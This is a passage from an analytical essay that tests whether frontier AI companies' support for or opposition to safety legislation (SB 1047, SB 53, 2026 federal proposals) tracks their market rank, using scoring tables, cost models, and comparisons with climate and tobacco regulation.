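The scores depend most on how Meta's stance on SB 53 is classified. If its remark that the bill was a step in the right direction counts as support, Meta changed sides twice, once to support SB 53 and once to oppose the federal proposals. The previous-stance rule then falls from 8 of 10 to 7 of 11, or from 80% to 64%. The catch-up version, with rank by revenue, also scores 7 of 11. No other defensible change to a single stance moves any score by more than about ten percentage points. For example, if Google counts as "against" in 2026 because its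 audits would be voluntary, the previous-stance rule rises to 9 of 10.

How companies are ranked can matter even more. Meta earns its money from advertising, so one could call it a laggard in AI revenue. That would lower the catch-up version's score from 7 of 10 to 5 and raise the rivals'-costs version's from 3 to 5. When rank is measured by capability, widening the cutoff for leaders from five points below the top to seven would raise the rivals'-costs version's score from 5 to 6. None of these changes would lift the rivals'-costs version above the previous-stance rule.

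The cells are also less independent than the percentages suggest. Altman, Hassabis and Musk posted their agreement within hours of Amodei's first pacing essay, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their federal plans within six weeks of one another that summer. The four "for" scores in 2026 may therefore reflect something closer to one shared decision than four separate ones. Without the 2026 column, only five cells remain. The previous-stance rule and the catch-up version by revenue predict all five correctly, and the rivals'-costs version by revenue predicts none.

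### Surprising cases are easier to find

Musk's support for SB 1047 made headlines because it was unexpected. If a small developer had opposed the bill, as the rivals'-costs version of the theory predicts, few reporters would have written about it. So cases that contradict the theory are more likely to be included in a table like this one.

Selective reporting can make rank look like a much worse predictor of stance than it is. Suppose rank correctly predicts 80 of every 100 stances, and reporters record all 20 surprises but only 20 of the 80 expected stances. In the public record, rank would then appear to predict stance only half the time.

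This affects the table less than the list of famous exceptions, because reporters follow OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic whatever they do. Most of the missing cells belong to companies further behind in the race. The Future of Life Institute found no public information on the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI for any of the three areas of law it compared, and the count has no entries for Mistral or Cohere. If most of the missing stances fit the rivals'-costs version, its true score is higher than 3 of 10. But to reach 80% by revenue, it would need another 25 stances that all fit.

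## Whether the theory can be repaired

With firms ranked by revenue, the rivals'-costs version predicted only three of ten stances correctly. Its defenders can still try to rescue it by adding a condition. The best candidates are the type of rule, what the company sells, what its people believe and which other rules it expects. Each of these explains some of the exceptions, but each also explains some of what rank was supposed to explain.

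### Costs that grow with revenue

The audit in the earlier example cost every company the same $10 million, but delaying a release costs a company more if it has more sales. Suppose a rule delays new models and costs each company 2% of its annual revenue.

| Duty | Company with $6 billion in revenue | Company with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | $10 million (0.17%) | $10 million (10%) |
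| Delay | $120 million (2%) | $2 million (2%) |
| Both | $130 million (2.2%) | $12 million (12%) |

The larger company gains from the delay only if it wins more than $120 million in profit from its rivals, but taking every customer of the smaller company would bring in $100 million in sales. A company with revenue R pays K + tR, where K is the fixed part of the cost and t is the share of revenue lost to the rule. As a fraction of revenue, this is K ÷ R + t, and only K ÷ R shrinks as the company grows.

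Under the repaired theory, leaders support rules with mostly fixed costs and resist rules whose cost grows with revenue. This fits 2024 well, when OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047. The bill's fines rose with the cost of the model, and a company's exposure to liability grows with its number of users. The two companies had also opposed an assessment before sale under the EU's AI Act, which would have delayed them. The theory also fits OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, in which the company accepted mandatory testing but gave the testing agency no power to block a release.

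SB 53 doesn't fit the theory. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents are small fixed costs, so OpenAI should have welcomed the bill. In June 2025 Amodei called for a federal law with similar duties. He pointed out that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Anthropic had also asked the White House that March for government testing of models. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, thought this would change little for the company. The duties in SB 53 would have cost all three companies little, but only Anthropic endorsed the bill.

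The repair is harder to defend in 2026, when several leaders asked for delay. In September, OpenAI asked Congress, among other things, to require models to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Hassabis wanted frontier models to pass tests before sale. Amodei wanted an agency that could block them, and later also a waiting period. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at about $67 billion a year, so a delay that lost it 2% of a year's revenue would cost about $1.3 billion.

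A defender could answer that a delay for every frontier developer only postpones sales, because customers who need the best model have nowhere else to go. In that case t is close to zero. But the assessment in the AI Act would also have applied to every developer selling in Europe, and the repair explains why leaders opposed it only if the resulting delay would have been costly. It can't also assume that a shared delay costs leaders almost nothing when they ask for one.

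Revenue thresholds cause another difficulty. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft law that would apply to developers of the most powerful models if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If each audit cost $10 million, two audits a year would take 4% of revenue from a company just above the threshold and 0.33% from the company with $6 billion. The company with $100 million would be exempt, so the rule would give a leader no advantage over the companies that fixed costs hurt most.

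The repaired theory predicts that when a bill contains both audits and delays, leading companies will lobby to keep the audits and remove the delays. A leading company that fought to keep a waiting period in a bill close to passage would contradict this prediction. Anthropic has not yet faced this choice, since its October draft bill left out the waiting period.

### What a company sells

A rule can cost two equally ranked companies very different amounts if they earn their money differently. A company that runs its model on its own computers and sells access can identify its customers and switch the model off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer do either. Duties to control a model after release are therefore much harder for an open-weight developer to meet, whatever its rank.

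Meta's opposition to SB 1047, when its best model was level with OpenAI's, makes sense on this view. Meta didn't earn its money by selling access to its models, so it had little to gain from burdening rivals that did. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 a widespread belief that giving away Llama 2 would help Meta by drawing outside developers to its models and improving its other businesses, especially advertising. The repair also explains some of the objections from Mistral, which releases open-weight models, and Microsoft's interest in rules that would create customers for its monitoring software.

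Differences in business model cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about SB 53, since both mainly sell access to closed models, to many of the same customers. Business models also don't easily account for Google's reversal, because Google earned most of its money from advertising both when it opposed SB 1047 and when it proposed a regulator.

Rank may still matter indirectly. Vipra and Korinek described Meta's open releases as an attempt to catch up with the market leaders. If companies release open weights because they are behind, and then oppose rules because they release open weights, rank is still the underlying cause. A company's stance should then change only after its rank and then its products have changed. A table that compares rank and stance in the same month could miss the connection.

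If the theory is right, companies that sell closed models should also support rules that fall mainly on open ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper alternatives. The same article cites a report that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Those warnings fit the theory, but OpenAI and Google also signed statements in support of open models that summer.

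Meta is a partial test of whether open release explains its stance. If it does, Meta should have softened when it stopped releasing its best models openly in 2026, but Zuckerberg still rejected a review before release that year. The result isn't decisive because Meta continues to release weaker models openly. If Meta ended open releases altogether and still opposed duties that are heavy only for open-weight developers, the repair would fail for Meta, the company it explains best.

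### What founders and staff believe

Some people who run AI companies may want a rule because they think it will prevent a disaster, even if it costs them money. Adding this to the inequality gives

G − C + B > 0

where B is the amount of profit that the company's leaders would give up for the rule's effect on safety. With B, the theory can explain Anthropic's steady support for safety laws and perhaps Musk's post about SB 1047. But B can be any size. If the only evidence that a company's leaders care about safety is that the company supported the rule, the inequality fits every case and explains none.

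Evidence of belief therefore has to come from something other than a firm's stance. Statements a founder made before owning an AI company are useful, such as Musk's warnings in 2014 and 2017. Private papers are better, especially if their authors never expected outsiders to read them. Minutes of the meetings at which OpenAI and Google decided to oppose SB 1047 would be more informative than published essays.

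What a firm does voluntarily is also evidence of what it believes, if it gives something up to do it. Anthropic's six-week training delay and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 are possible examples, while xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report suggests less concern about safety. Resignations and job offers can show what staff believe if people give their reasons at the time and lose something by leaving.

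Von Thun thinks many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial motives also matter a great deal. If belief and commercial interest both favour the same rule, a company's stance is not enough to tell which one mattered. The two can be separated only when the company expects to lose money on the rule.

Beliefs about AI's dangers also explain little of the firms' disagreements in 2024 and 2025. Altman and Amodei have both warned of severe dangers from AI, but OpenAI resisted SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed it. Staff may disagree with their bosses, so anyone repairing the theory this way must specify whose beliefs count and how much influence those people have over the company's lobbyists.

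A change of leadership would be a good test of whether beliefs decide a company's stance. If they do, replacing a worried chief executive with an unworried one should change the stance even though the company's products and rank stay the same. To keep the test fair, someone who didn't know the company's positions would have to judge both executives' beliefs from what they had said and done before the change.

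### The rules a company expects

A company may accept a rule to avoid unpredictable federal intervention, as the earlier inequality with D showed, and the same reasoning applies to state laws. Suppose a federal law would cost a company F, and without it there is a probability p that states pass laws costing S in total. If the federal law would replace those state laws, the company should support it if

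p × S > F

With F at $40 million and S at $80 million, the dividing line is a probability of 50%. A company that raises its estimate from 30% to 80% will switch from opposing the federal law to supporting it, even though neither its rank nor the law has changed. The law still costs the company $40 million compared with having no rule.

This may explain the reversals of OpenAI and Google. In early 2025 they had reason to expect very little federal regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the Trump administration treated safety rules as a threat to American leadership, and how OpenAI and Google both cited competition with other countries in their proposals for the White House's AI plan. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and probably Illinois had given the companies good reason to expect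 more state rules, whatever Congress did.

OpenAI's requests in 2026 fit this well. Its June blueprint, as quoted by thezvi, would have overridden "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". In September the company promised to support state legislation until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that OpenAI praises "reverse federalism" while its president helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state law. A company can hold both positions if it wants uniform rules and is willing to get them from either Congress or the states.

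Anthropic's October draft also fits. It would have replaced state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the draft would have been a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

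Anthropic may also have been giving up much less than it seems by supporting a power to block releases. Federal export restrictions had kept two of its models off the market from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft would have required a court order and barred federal agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. It's unclear whether these limits would have applied to export controls. If they did, Anthropic was proposing a narrower power than the one the government had just used against it.

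However, expectations don't explain why Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025. A company that only wanted to avoid state rules would have welcomed the ban. He complained that without a federal plan it would bring "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy. His November 2026 essay is as much a problem for this repair, because he wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, which gives up the main benefit that p × S > F assumes. Meta faced the same likely state laws as OpenAI and Google but did not follow those companies.

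A court ruling may test the repair. If xAI won its challenge to California's training-data law on broad grounds, disclosure laws in other states would be in danger and p would fall. OpenAI and Google should then lose interest in a binding federal law. If they still lobbied for one just as hard, the repair would be wrong about them. The estimate of p would have to come from forecasts recorded beforehand, because otherwise a defender could use a company's actions to infer its expectations.

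### Climate legislation

The general idea that companies support rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves has held up fairly well in another industry. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard studied the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. Kennard estimates that at least about 35% of the companies lobbying on the bill supported it, and about a third of those supporters were electric utilities.

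She counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. Since she could not observe what the bill would cost each company, she used location as a substitute. A company's rivals were likely to face high costs if many of them were in postal districts that had coal reserves or whose power stations relied heavily on coal. She then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other measured factors constant.

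| Factor | Coal in power generation (531 companies) | Coal reserves (2,724 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' likely costs | 23.81 (8.81) | 3.47 (1.20) |
| The company's own likely costs | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.21 (0.41) |
| Market share | −1.17 (4.67) | 0.35 (1.72) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty. Researchers usually take an estimate seriously if it is at least about twice its standard error, and only the estimates for rivals' costs meet that threshold. In the larger sample, increasing the share of rivals in coal districts by ten percentage points raises the odds of support by about 41%.

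Kennard's results partly support the theory about AI companies. She found support for its central mechanism, the burden on rivals, but no detectable effect of market share, her closest measure to rank by revenue. The standard errors on market share are large enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and the results are correlations based on geography. The estimate for energy-intensive manufacturers also changes from strongly negative in the smaller sample to positive in the larger one, which suggests that some of the groups contain very few supporters.

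Kennard's mathematical model also shows how large a cost advantage has to be. If only two companies compete, the cleaner one gains from regulation only if the rule adds less than half as much to its cost per unit as to its rival's. With N companies, of which the rule covers M, a covered company gains if

c < (M − 1) ÷ N × average c of its covered rivals

where c is the amount that the rule adds to the cost of one unit. If five companies compete and the rule covers all of them, a company needs a cost below 80% of its rivals' average. If two of the five are foreign and escape the rule, the figure drops to 40%. An American AI company that competes with Chinese open-weight models would therefore need a much bigger advantage over its American rivals before a purely American rule paid off. The model only covers costs that rise with output, so it says little about audits.

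Genovese (2019) likewise argues that the cost of cutting pollution rarely determines an industry's view of climate agreements by itself. It matters more in industries exposed to foreign trade, where companies may be less able to absorb the cost of regulation.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The best-known case supporting the rivals'-costs version of the theory is tobacco regulation. In June 2009 President Obama signed a law giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports that Philip Morris eagerly supported it, while competitors complained that it would strengthen the market leader. Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American market in late 2008, according to Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. The theory predicts this split between the leader and smaller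 firms, because restrictions on advertising would make it harder for lesser-known brands to challenge Marlboro.

Rank, however, can't explain why Philip Morris changed its position on FDA regulation, because the company was the market leader throughout. It had joined the other large tobacco companies in fighting regulation all the way to the Supreme Court, then reversed its position in February 2000, a month before the Court ruled in the industry's favour.

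*Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009), a law student's article written shortly before the law passed, gives several other reasons. Public opinion had turned against the industry, states had won huge settlements, and Philip Morris's shares had lost $83.2 billion in value in 1998 and 1999. Barker cites research on internal documents showing that the company thought regulation was "inevitable" and preferred to get it from a Republican Congress. Barker adds that a federal law would replace a patchwork of state and local rules. When an early draft omitted protection from damages claims under state law, the company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that he would do everything possible to defeat it.

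These documents are the kind of private evidence that is missing for the AI companies, and they support the repair based on expectations more than the one based on rank. Barker also doubts the usual story about rivals, because limits on advertising might shrink the whole market, including Philip Morris's sales, and the 1998 settlement with the states had already removed most tobacco advertising. He opposed the bill and was looking for ways it favoured Philip Morris, but still concluded that the split in the industry "remains a mystery".

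OpenAI's appeal to Congress to act before it adjourned in December 2026 resembles Philip Morris's preference for a friendly legislature, but the resemblance matters only if OpenAI expected the next Congress to be harsher.

### A theory that cannot fail

The greatest danger to the theory is its flexibility. Its two versions always predict opposite stances, so someone who chose whichever version fit each case would get all ten cases right, even if every company had chosen its stance by flipping a coin.

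The repairs make a good fit by chance even more likely. A defender who can choose between two versions and two measures of rank, and can use or ignore each of the four repairs, has 2 × 2 × 2⁴ = 64 theories to choose from. If ten stances were decided by coin flips, a single theory would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. If the 64 theories' predictions were independent, the chance that at least one theory did so would be about 50%. Many of them make similar predictions, so the true figure is lower, but a good score from the best of the 64 would still be little evidence for the theory.

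To avoid this, an advocate of the theory would have to write down several things before the companies take sides:

- which version applies, on what measure of rank, at what date and with what cutoff for leaders
- which duties in the bill are fixed costs, which grow with revenue, and which companies they cover
- which facts about a company's business would change the prediction, taken from its accounts or its record of releasing models
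- what evidence will establish beliefs and expectations, all of it older than the stance
- how to count conditional support, silence and the positions of trade associations
- how well the theory must do, and against what alternative

The obvious alternative to the theory is the simpler rule that a company will repeat its previous stance. Both could be tested on twenty new stances. The theory would have to predict at least fifteen correctly before luck became an unlikely explanation, and it would also have to predict more of them correctly than the simpler rule does.

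The FRONTIER Act shows why the theory's details have to be settled before the firms' positions are known. The Act's continuing assessment is largely a fixed cost, so the repair based on the type of rule predicts that leaders will support it. But the duty applies only to the very largest developers, so the original reasoning about rivals' costs predicts that leaders will oppose it. An advocate of the theory who waits to see what OpenAI and Anthropic do can count either support or opposition as a success.
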